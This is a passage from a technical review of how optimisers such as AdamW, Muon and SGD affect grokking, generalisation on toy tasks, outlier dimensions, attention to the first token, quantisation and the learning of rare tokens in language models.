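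The difference between the last two columns matters because a network can lose a solution after finding it. In Wang's main comparison, networks lost the solution with AdamW and not with Muon, but *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports the opposite. Muon again generalised sooner, after a median of 5,400 steps compared with 8,300 for AdamW. But when a one-layer network was trained on addition with Muon, its accuracy later fell below 95 per cent at 194 checks, compared with none in the AdamW reference run. Changing the learning rate or weight decay of the output layer did not stop the collapses. AdamW was also unstable at its fastest setting, so the experimenters chose a slower one for the comparison, but they found no fully stable setting for Muon.

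Some of the disagreement may come from the settings and from how long each experiment continued after the first success. In Wang's separate test of several learning rates, Muon took 4,744 steps to stay above the threshold at the learning rate used in the table. The finding that Muon groks sooner is therefore better supported than any claim about which optimiser keeps the solution. Small changes to Muon may also have a large effect. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) introduces a variant that grokked 8 and 20 times sooner than Muon on two addition tasks, though with only one run on each.

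### Whether the circuit differs too

A change in the delay before grokking does not necessarily mean a change in the circuit, but Wang did find two differences between the weights learned with Muon and with AdamW. At the point of grokking, the largest singular value was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW, which is consistent with Muon's bias toward a small spectral norm. With AdamW, the embedding concentrated on some of the 48 possible frequencies $k$, as one would expect from a trigonometric circuit, but with Muon it used nearly all of them equally. (If Wang's measure is the usual sum of squared shares, the values correspond to about 12 and 45 equally strong frequencies.) AdamW trained the embedding in both cases, so this second difference must have come from the hidden matrices.

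Wang concludes that Muon reaches a different solution from AdamW's sparse circuit, but the evidence is weak because a random embedding also contains all frequencies in nearly equal strength. Since the embedding has 128 dimensions for only 97 numbers, the next matrix can extract whichever frequencies the circuit uses. To show that the embedding had moved away from its random start, Wang reports that both optimisers changed it by about 100 per cent of its initial size. However, weight decay could produce the same figure by shrinking the embedding almost to zero, which would leave its mix of frequencies intact. Wang calls the frequency measure a coarse proxy, and it does not distinguish clocks from pizzas. Measuring the frequencies in the hidden activations would be more informative.

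### A digit and a pixel

In modular addition, both AdamW and Muon eventually find a solution that generalises. Dragutinović and colleagues, who also proved that Spectral GD learns linear attention heads together, designed three tasks in which the two optimisers reach different solutions.

The first task uses MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The experimenters added one bright pixel to every training image, in a position that depended on the digit. A network could therefore classify the image by the digit's shape or by the pixel's position. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on images without the pixel and on images with a misleading one, such as a 3 with the pixel for a 2.

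On the misleading images, the SGD-trained network followed the digit more often than the pixel, while the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. In both networks, a linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could perfectly recover either the digit or the pixel's label, so the optimiser had changed how strongly each cue influenced the output, not whether the network represented it.

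SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright, judged by each run's best accuracy on images without the pixel. This would be expected if SGD learns the stronger feature first and Muon learns both together. SGD would then learn the digit first when the pixel is faint, but the shortcut first when the pixel is bright. A similar reversal occurred when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images contained the pixel.

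Adam also did worse than SGD in the original version of the task, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam relied less on shortcuts. The two results are compatible if the coloured patches and digits that Vasudeva and colleagues used were strong features, like the bright pixel. Using each run's best accuracy probably overstates the practical benefit of SGD, because finding when accuracy peaks requires test images without the shortcut.

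### Seven domains and one shared code

The second task has seven input domains and seven output domains, as a simple stand-in for a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain encodes the numbers 1 to 4 with its own four vectors, and the network has to map each number to a fixed output vector that is the same for all domains. Each input domain has its own encoder matrix and each output domain its own decoder matrix, but all share one 64-dimensional hidden layer. The network has no nonlinearities.

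During training, input domain 1 occurs only with output domains 1 and 2, input domain 2 only with 2 and 3, and so on around a ring, so the network is trained on 14 of the 49 possible combinations. If all encoders map their inputs to the same hidden code, every decoder works with every encoder, and the network also handles the other 35 combinations. The training loss does not require a shared code, because the hidden layer has enough room to give each input domain a separate one.

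Dragutinović and colleagues report that SGD found the shared code. The network it trained gave the right outputs for all 49 combinations, and the shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the smallest possible for this task. Spectral GD also reached zero training loss, but its network failed on unseen combinations and had a shared layer with a much higher effective rank.

The two rules' different growth rates may explain this. Under plain gradient descent, a hidden direction that serves many combinations grows faster than one that serves only one, because each combination adds to its gradient. As with the strong component in the two-layer linear network, the shared directions then fit the data before the specialised ones have become large. Spectral GD removes this advantage because its steps are equal, so the solution it reaches depends on other things, such as the random starting weights.

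This is the clearest of the three results, because the experimenters know every solution and can see the difference in rank directly. But it depends on an unusually simple set-up, with a linear network and an identical task in every domain. For text and images, sharing everything would be wrong, so a bias towards it could hurt performance.

### Counting in cycles

The third task uses a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence moves around a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. A skip of 3 from 1 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, and a skip of −2 from 7 gives 7, 5, 3, 1, 7. The model predicts each next number. It trains on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test is whether it can also continue sequences with a skip of −2.

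With SGD, the model predicted the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as the skip of 2. With Muon, it learned the training skips but did poorly on −2. The weights differed as the theory of linear attention suggests. The SGD solution was nearly low-rank and relied mainly on one of the two heads, while the Muon solution used both heads more equally.

Dragutinović and colleagues repeated the experiment with many changes. The table shows whether the model managed the unseen skip.

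| Version of the experiment | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No |
| Three or four heads per layer | Yes | No |
| Skip −1 unseen instead of −2 | Yes | No |
| Cross-entropy (logarithmic) loss instead of squared error | No | No |
| With layer normalisation | No | No |
| With feed-forward layers | No | No |
| Heads of rank 8 or 4 instead of 12 | No | Not reported |

Adam and AdamW failed in the original version as well. Adding weight decay or introducing the skips in stages did not help Muon. It also failed with a single head per layer, so spreading the work across heads cannot fully explain its failure.

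Another attempt imitated the order in which gradient descent learns. The experimenters first let the optimiser update only part of the first head, then gradually the rest of that head, and finally the second head. This helped AdamW with the unseen skip, although the benefit varied strongly with the learning rate. They could not use the method with Muon because it orthogonalises whole matrices. The result supports the idea that the order of learning matters, since the data, loss and architecture stayed the same.

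It is less clear what rule the SGD-trained model learned. Every sequence repeats after eight steps, whatever the skip, so a model could predict most of the sequence by copying the number eight places earlier, without using the skip. This rule would also work for a skip of −2. A low average loss does not distinguish copying from learning to add and subtract around the cycle, but testing only the first eight numbers would separate the two.

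### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a case with no gap in the data, comparing two networks that each draw one picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates, including its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the complete picture, and recording one hidden neuron's output at every pixel produces a picture of what that neuron computes.

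The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing which ones should have offspring. Users chose whatever looked interesting, with no fixed target, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved one into an equivalent layered architecture, gave it new random weights, and trained it with SGD to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull, which it did with no visible difference.

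The networks differ greatly inside. The evolved one has left-right symmetry in its early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The SGD network has irregular patterns in its layers and becomes symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the SGD network only distort the picture.

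Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled. Fractured means that the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, for example by drawing each half of the face separately. Entangled means that mechanisms affect one another when they should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, and that this may limit generalisation and further learning in large models too.

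Kumar and colleagues also looked at principal components and changed the weights in random directions, to address the objection that a rotation of the activations might reveal tidier features than individual neurons do. The SGD network still looked disordered, including when they used only ReLU neurons.

A more serious problem is that the comparison changes several things at once. The evolved network had no fixed target, grew from a small network, and acquired symmetry long before its picture looked like a skull. In earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when it was given a picture to reproduce. They therefore suspect the fixed target more than SGD itself, and they use "conventional SGD" to mean training a fixed architecture towards a single objective. The choice of picture also favours the evolved network, because the skull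 picture exists only because that network produced it, and users had selected the network's ancestors for interesting variations.

### Follow-up work on fractured networks

Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can find more orderly networks in the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network but randomised most of its weights. Training with Adam then produced some symmetric, interpretable features, but only with suitable settings. They also found that removing near-duplicate neurons from a dense network could reveal a more orderly one, in one case reducing it from 5,477 weights to 343. The best network depth differed from picture to picture.

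To score a network, Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Optimisers that reached a lower training loss scored higher, and Muon reached a lower loss than Adam. This suggests that Muon does not generally produce less orderly representations. One weakness of the score is that a network in which single weights have little effect would also do well.

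People may not be essential to the evolutionary approach either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. The network that generated its skull picture was less fractured than the one trained with SGD, but it did not have separate controls for the mouth or eyes.

The networks draw the same picture, so Lehman and Stanley (2026), who both helped propose the original hypothesis, tested whether the difference between them matters when they are trained further. The simplest example in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* is the function $|x|$. A hand-built network can compute it as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, with one weight that sets the slope on both sides. They repeatedly trained networks to change the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, using only positive $x$, and then measured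 the error on negative $x$. The hand-built network forgot much less than SGD-trained ones. Evolved networks had a similar advantage on pictures when retrained on one region.

The advantage depended on what the networks had to learn next. The hand-built network avoided forgetting only when the slope changed in at least five small steps, and it forgot more than the SGD networks when the new target was a sawtooth. An evolved skull network did not resist forgetting when the new picture had an arbitrary X painted on one side. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more, which suggests that part of their advantage comes from being compact.

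Sheppard, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues encouraged regular representations during gradient descent by training a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalising the first network when its activations were hard to compress. This produced more regular features in the picture-drawing networks. On division modulo 97, it also reduced the typical number of steps to grokking by a factor of about 12, compared with weight decay alone. Gradient descent can therefore reach such representations when the loss rewards them. Because the ordinary loss doesn't, other influences, including the optimiser, have to determine whether training produces them.

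### From chosen gaps to language models

The experiments show that two optimisers can fit the same data perfectly and still learn different functions or different internal structure. The same could happen in language models, because no collection of text contains every combination of languages, subjects and skills. In a small task, however, the experimenter knows which rule the missing combinations should test and designs the data around it. In text, a rule that the model should ideally apply across contexts might be a strong regularity or a faint one, and the optimisers ranked in opposite orders in those two cases in the pixel experiment.

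The cycle experiment is especially hard to extend to large language models. These models use a logarithmic loss, normalisation and feed-forward layers, and adding any one of these to the small network removed the advantage of SGD. The positive result therefore holds only under conditions that no large language model meets. The effect could still occur in a large model, since the small network may have needed different settings once a component was added.

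Most of the striking contrasts are also between SGD and another optimizer, while developers choose between AdamW and Muon. Networks trained with either of these grokked modular addition but failed on the unseen skip. The pixel experiment compared SGD with Muon and Adam, and the routing experiment compared SGD only with Spectral GD, so neither included AdamW. The toy tasks therefore give little reason to expect that replacing AdamW with Muon would make a language model worse at finding shared rules.

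Another difference is that grokking networks see a few thousand examples many times, which makes memorising all of them a possible solution. A language model sees most of its text only once or a few times, so memorising it helps much less. Dragutinović and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a result by Liu, Wang and Zhang in which GPT-2 models trained and finetuned with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam or SGD. But a model can memorise more text and still learn the general rule, so testing the hypothesis would require withholding particular combinations from the training text and comparing how models trained with each optimiser handle them.

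## Language-model experiments: Adam and the outlier dimensions

Researchers can't list every solution that a language model's training might have reached, as they can for a small task, but they can look for traces of the optimiser. One of the clearest is in the residual stream. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few of the stream's coordinates, called outlier dimensions, take values up to 20 times as large as those of any other coordinate.

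It is odd for a strong feature to lie along a single coordinate, though its strength alone would not be surprising. The architecture gives individual coordinates almost no special meaning, because every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. As with two successive linear layers, rotating the writing matrices' output and undoing the rotation in the reading matrices does not change what the model computes, although normalisation layers can break this symmetry slightly. A feature could therefore lie in any direction, and a random direction spreads its length over all the coordinates.

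A basis is privileged if its individual axes behave differently from random directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for what creates such a basis.

### The kurtosis test

Their test takes the stream vector $h$ at one token and treats its $d$ coordinates as samples from a distribution. With $\bar h$ for the average coordinate, the kurtosis is

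$$\frac{\frac1d\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)^2\Big)^2}.$$

The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like Gaussian samples, and sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian. If all features point in random directions, the kurtosis should therefore be about 3, the Gaussian value. Elhage and colleagues average the kurtosis over many tokens. Others subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis.

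Changing one coordinate to 20 in a vector of 1,280 Gaussian coordinates with variance one raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A random rotation then spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, at about 0.56 each, and the kurtosis drops back to 3. The rotation doesn't change the vector's length, and a later layer with suitably rotated weights can compute the same things from it.

A kurtosis well above 3 is thus good evidence of a privileged basis. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence against one, since the features themselves might have Gaussian values. It also does not rule out very large activations along a direction that is not aligned with any axis.

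### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues studied a model with 200 million parameters and counted any activation with magnitude above 6 as an outlier. In a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 dimensions. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the outlier dimensions. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean from every coordinate and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both operations depend on the axes. The researchers replaced it with a version that only divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies it by one learned number. The new model performed just as well, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

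The researchers also found evidence against rounding error as an explanation for the outlier dimensions. Computers lose digits when they add a small number to a large one, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating all the weights of the trained model, which mixes the coordinates, barely changed its loss of about 3.02.

To test for an effect during training, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with a single rotation, however, the vectors had heavy tails again after passing through the rotation into a layer. These tails nearly disappeared in the model with many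 rotations.

The outliers therefore follow the axes of the weights, not those of the stream, and become large only when all layers share the same axes. This is consistent with Adam being the cause, since it rescales each weight's step separately. But Elhage and colleagues inferred Adam's role by ruling out other explanations. They did not train a model without it, and they said an unidentified mechanism could still be involved.

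### What a rotation does to each update rule

An update rule is rotationally equivariant if rotating the axes only rotates its steps. For a rule that turns a gradient $G$ into a step $S(G)$, this means

$$S(QGP^\top)=Q\,S(G)\,P^\top$$

for any rotations $Q$ of the output axes and $P$ of the input axes. Consider the gradient from the earlier worked step, for which Adam's first step was the all-ones matrix, and rotate both sets of axes by 45 degrees:

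$$\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For an equivariant rule, the two columns below must agree.

| Rule | Original step, rotated afterwards | Step computed from the rotated gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$ |
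| Adam, no averaging | $\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Muon, exact | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ |

SGD and Muon pass, and Adam does not.

For SGD, this property extends to a whole training run. Momentum and weight decay are equivariant too, and random starting weights are as likely to have one orientation as any other. If the architecture also treats all directions alike, rotating the starting weights rotates every later step, and all rotated versions of the final model are equally likely. A large feature could then line up with an axis only by coincidence, but this isn't guaranteed under Adam.

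### Replacing Adam, or only its axes

The direct test is to train the same model with both optimisers. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, the excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum. Both runs reached the same loss, so the difference cannot be due to SGD having learned less. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to get there, which was practical only because the model was so small.

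Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared more optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
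| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

RMSProp divides gradients by their typical size, as Adam does, but has no momentum. It still produced outliers, so the division is enough to cause them. SGD with momentum trained for longer than Adam and so reached a better perplexity, but it had almost no outliers.

The last row is the most informative because OrthoAdam differs from Adam in only one way, whereas SGD differs in many. OrthoAdam, introduced by Kaul and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$, computes the usual Adam update in those coordinates, and multiplies the result by $Q^\top$ to return to the original ones. Each set of parameters has its own $Q$. The optimiser keeps Adam's adaptive steps and speed, but its axes no longer line up with those of the weights. In longer runs, with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, it matched Adam's perplexity to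 within about 0.2.

All the runs in the table used a modified softmax and a normalisation layer with a single scale. Without these changes to the architecture, OrthoAdam did not remove the outliers. The kurtosis was 188 with ordinary LayerNorm, 381 with a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate, and 323 with the ordinary softmax. Separate scales favour the axes regardless of the optimiser, which may be why rotating Adam's calculation was not enough. Kaul and colleagues did not report SGD runs with the ordinary architecture.

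It is also unclear whether OrthoAdam makes large directions smaller or only rotates them away from the axes. In the 350-million-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the average largest activation, excluding the first token, from about 3,800 to 333. Randomly spreading a single value of 3,800 over the model's 1,024 coordinates would leave a largest value of about 400, so rotation could explain most of this drop. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the drop from 7,051 to 132 is much too large for rotation alone to explain.

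The equivariance argument shows that Adam can favour the axes, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow so large. Kaul and colleagues noticed that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have given these weights relatively large updates. The theory that AdamW favours solutions whose largest weight is small does not predict this.

Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models in 4-bit arithmetic in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*. They found that large outlier values moved from coordinate to coordinate early in training, around step 400, but stayed in a small, fixed set of coordinates by step 15,000.

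### The part played by the architecture

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) explain how the architecture can encourage outliers. They use a different kurtosis from the one above. They average each coordinate's squared value over tokens to get $m_j$, then divide the mean of $m_j^2$ by the square of the mean of $m_j$. This kurtosis equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large and $d$ when one dominates completely, so its values are not comparable with those above.

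Stack the stream vectors of many tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Then

$$\sum_{i,j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The right-hand side adds up the squared dot products between token vectors, so it is large when those vectors are similar. The left-hand side must then be large too. Its diagonal terms measure outlier dimensions, and its other terms measure correlations between coordinates.

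If two tokens both have the vector $(1.41,0)$, the kurtosis is 2, the highest possible for two coordinates. Rotating by 45 degrees turns both vectors into $(1,1)$ and lowers the kurtosis to 1, but does not change the dot products. If the vectors are instead $(1.41,0)$ and $(0,1.41)$, the kurtosis is 1 and no rotation can raise it. A strong outlier dimension thus needs a direction that many tokens share and something that aligns that direction with an axis. The architecture and the data influence the shared direction, and Adam can align it with an axis.

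Measurements by He and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layer with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar token representations. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000, and the average cosine similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. He and colleagues then designed a transformer block that replaces the usual normalisation layers with a smaller weight on each layer's output and direct control of the attention scores. In 7-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, peak kurtosis was under 10 with this block and over 600 with the standard block, at about the same loss. Using Adam is therefore not enough to produce large outliers.

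Changing only the optimiser also reduced outliers. SOAP runs AdamW in rotated axes, much like OrthoAdam, but derives the rotation from the gradients. In a model with 125 million parameters and ordinary LayerNorm, it lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Raising Adam's constant $\epsilon$, which brings its steps closer to those of SGD, also reduced outliers in most runs, but it slowed learning considerably in the 7-billion-parameter model. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from combining standard normalisation with an optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately.

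Feed-forward layers can amplify the outliers further. Many recent models use SwiGLU layers, which multiply two projections of the same input. If the weights of the two projections point in similar directions, the output grows with the square of the input. Dong and colleagues saw the two sets of weights become steadily more aligned during training. Earlier work attributes this alignment to long training with weight decay.

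Muon might prevent outliers because its steps are equivariant. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 when Muon trained the hidden matrices and Adam trained the embeddings. It fell to 361 when Muon trained the embeddings too.

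Their full recipe reduced it to 0.04. It keeps Adam for the embeddings but adds a single normalisation scale and two trainable matrices that mix the coordinates, one after the embedding and one before the output head. The model stayed free of outliers when Park and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens. These results agree with the symmetry argument, according to which every part that touches the stream must treat all directions alike. Developers who use Muon usually leave the embeddings to AdamW and keep separate normalisation scales, so their models may well have outlier dimensions too.

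### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads in language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers often discuss this together with outlier dimensions. Kaul and colleagues report that the first token receives the most attention in up to 98 per cent of cases in popular models such as Llama.

They trace this to the softmax, which forces a head's attention to add up to one. A head that finds nothing relevant must still attend somewhere, and the first token is the only one visible from every position. When they let the first ten tokens see one another, the fifth token attracted the attention instead. Their modified softmax, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator:

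$$\text{softmax-1}(x_i)=\frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

If all the scores are very negative, the head can now attend to almost nothing. This change reduced the first token's share of all attention from 46 to 4 per cent, without hurting performance.

The first token also has the most extreme activations, so there may be a common cause. Kaul and colleagues varied the softmax and the optimiser separately in models with 130 million parameters and measured kurtosis at the first token and at the other tokens.

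| Architecture | Softmax | Optimiser | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | Adam | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | Adam | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | Ordinary | Adam | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | Adam | 208 | 181 |
| Llama 2 | Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 436 | 170 |
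| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | 4 | 7 |

They conclude that the two phenomena are unrelated. In GPT-2 the two separate fairly cleanly, since softmax-1 mainly affects the first token and OrthoAdam mainly affects the others. But in the Llama 2 model, OrthoAdam had no effect on either until they also changed the softmax. The phenomena are distinct, but the softmax seems able to sustain outliers at other tokens too.

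Park and colleagues provide better evidence that attention heads can concentrate on particular tokens without outlier dimensions. The heads in their outlier-free model still did so, by giving those tokens high scores instead of giving all the others extremely low ones.

Dong and colleagues nevertheless regard the softmax as a source of outliers, because a head can ignore a token only by giving it a much lower score than another token. During their training run, the largest score rose from 4 to 10. A model with linear attention, which has no softmax, had lighter tails overall, although its gates produced large values. The researchers compared two model families, Qwen3 and GLA, so other differences may have contributed.

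### Quantisation

Much of the interest in outliers comes from quantisation, which means storing a model's weights, and often its activations, with few bits. Simple methods divide the range up to the largest value into equal steps. With 4 bits, for example, each value can be stored as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. If the largest value is 20, each step is about 2.9, and any value smaller than about 1.4 in magnitude rounds to zero. This removes about 85 per cent of the other values if they are Gaussian with mean zero and variance one.

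In several experiments, models with fewer outliers degraded less when their numbers were stored with fewer bits. Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter models with 4 bits each. The perplexity of the ordinary Adam model rose from 13.4 to 3,578, while that of the model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 rose from 13.3 to 13.6. He and colleagues used 8 bits for both weights and activations, and perplexity rose from 15.4 to 59 for the model trained with AdamW and from 14.8 to 16.4 for the one trained with SOAP.

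Park and colleagues quantized weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits, and averaged scores on ten benchmarks. The Adam-trained model's average fell from 41.5 to 26.8, while the full recipe's fell from 41.4 to 37.5. Muon without the recipe's other changes scored close to Adam, at 29.0 with Adam on the embeddings and 26.3 without it.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) obtained a very different ranking. They trained models with six optimisers, compared them at equal validation loss, and quantised their weights and activations to 4 bits. Muon's models had the smallest outliers, measured as the ratio of a vector's largest value to its median, and Shampoo's had the largest. Yet at 1.5 billion parameters, the average benchmark score after quantisation was 63.9 for Shampoo, 62.5 for AdamW and 47.8 for Muon. Muon scored slightly higher than AdamW in the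 smallest models, but it scored lower from 350 million parameters upwards, and the gap widened with size.

Their explanation is that outliers determine how much error a layer adds, but not what happens to that error in later layers. They split the total error after each layer into error carried over from earlier layers, newly added error, and an interaction between the two. A measure built on this total predicted the quantised models' accuracy well, whereas kurtosis did not. Muon's more even singular values might make carried-over error worse, though the experiment did not establish this. If a matrix amplifies the signal fourfold and leaves other directions unamplified, random error shrinks relative to the signal. A matrix with equal singular values leaves their ratio unchanged.

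The studies also started from different baselines. Vlassis and colleagues' AdamW model lost only a few points, so it cannot have had outliers as damaging as those in Park and colleagues' Adam model. Its architecture normalises queries and keys, which may have limited the outliers. The large outliers under Shampoo are harder to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that optimisers of this kind reduce outliers. The results may differ partly because Vlassis and colleagues measured individual tokens near the output, while He and colleagues averaged each coordinate over tokens in several layers.

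Outliers do not explain every failure under Adam either. In *When Flat Minima Fail*, Armstrong (2026) quantised the weights of 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-160m to 4 bits. Late in the run, the increase in perplexity from quantisation grew from about 11 to 517 per cent, although the full-precision perplexity hardly changed. Over the same period, the excess kurtosis of the weights peaked at 27.9 and then fell to 3.3. Armstrong did not quantise the activations, so activation outliers may still cause problems of their own.

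Switching optimisers after pretraining seems to be too late to remove outliers. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, fine-tuned an AdamW-pretrained vision model with Muon and found that large outliers remained. This would be expected from equivariance, since an update rule that treats all directions alike has no tendency to turn existing features away from the axes. *S2D* traced the outliers to the largest singular values of the weights, and penalising those values directly worked better than switching to Muon.

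Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning language models with Muon made quantisation less harmful. They have since withdrawn that conclusion because a software default had replaced Muon with AdamW in their runs.

### Whether outliers do useful work

Kaul and colleagues consider outlier dimensions an artefact of the optimiser, partly because the same coordinates are large for every input. *TWEO* (2026) likewise describes extreme outliers as mechanical products of training, independent of the data. But a value that is the same for every input can still be useful, for example by changing the scale of the other coordinates.

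*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that a large outlier lets the model shrink the rest of a vector through normalisation, which divides the vector by its root mean square. If a vector has 1,280 coordinates of typical size 1 and one of them grows to 400, the root mean square becomes 11.2, and the other coordinates shrink to about 0.09 after normalisation.

If outliers serve as a means of rescaling, they should become unnecessary once the model has another way to rescale. In models with 24 billion parameters, a normalisation layer with a built-in gate kept activations small throughout training. In another version, which had an extra learnable scale for each coordinate, outliers surged during the first tenth of training and then largely disappeared, while a few of the new scales grew large, as if they had replaced the outliers. The gated version lost the least from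 4-bit quantisation, 1.23 points compared with 2.76 for the version with learnable scales.

The two views are partly compatible. The root mean square depends only on a vector's length, so a large direction spread across several axes could rescale the other features just as well. A model may therefore need a large direction for rescaling, while Adam helps explain why that direction lines up with an axis. The alignment appears unnecessary, since Elhage and colleagues' rotated models and Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam models performed as well as models with outliers.

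## Language-model experiments: common and rare tokens

Adam's separate scaling of each weight's updates creates outliers, but it also helps language models learn rare tokens. The output matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and a common token's row gets far more training signal than a rare one's.

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the 1,000 most common tokens would make up 66 per cent of the text. The other 49,000 would make up 34 per cent, although each would occur less than once in 11,000 tokens. An optimiser that makes little progress on rare tokens therefore leaves the average loss high. Poor progress on the rare class matters less in a two-class problem with a 99-to-1 split, because it affects only 1 per cent of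 the examples.

### Learning speed and frequency

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, analyse a model simple enough to solve. Each of $c$ tokens follows its own context, which has its own weights and occurs with frequency $\pi_k$. Let $m$ be the lead of the right token's score over the others, and $p$ the probability the model gives the right token. If the weights start at zero, gradient flow gives

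$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\pi_k\,\frac{c}{c-1}\,(1-p).$$

Since $p$ depends only on $m$, a token's frequency affects only how fast it is learned. A token 1,000 times rarer takes exactly 1,000 times as long to reach any given loss. Under sign descent, the correct token's score rises and the others fall at unit speed, so the lead is $2t$ for every token, whatever its frequency.

Raising the learning rate does not fix gradient descent's slow learning of rare tokens, because common tokens limit how high the rate can go. In a simplified model, each token's loss is the parabola $\frac12w^2$, weighted by the token's frequency $\pi_k$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies the error $w$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$. For a common token with frequency 0.1, a learning rate of 10 removes the error in one step, and any rate above 20 makes it grow. At a rate of 10, a token with frequency 0.0001 needs about 4,600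 steps to reduce its error to 1 per cent of its initial value. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 takes both tokens' weights from 1 to 0 in 100 steps.

The advantage of sign descent depends on how steeply token frequencies fall with rank $k$, where $k = 1$ is the most common token. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies linear models that predict each token from only the previous one. As the problem's dimension grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent if frequencies fall as $1/k$ or more slowly, but worse if they fall faster.

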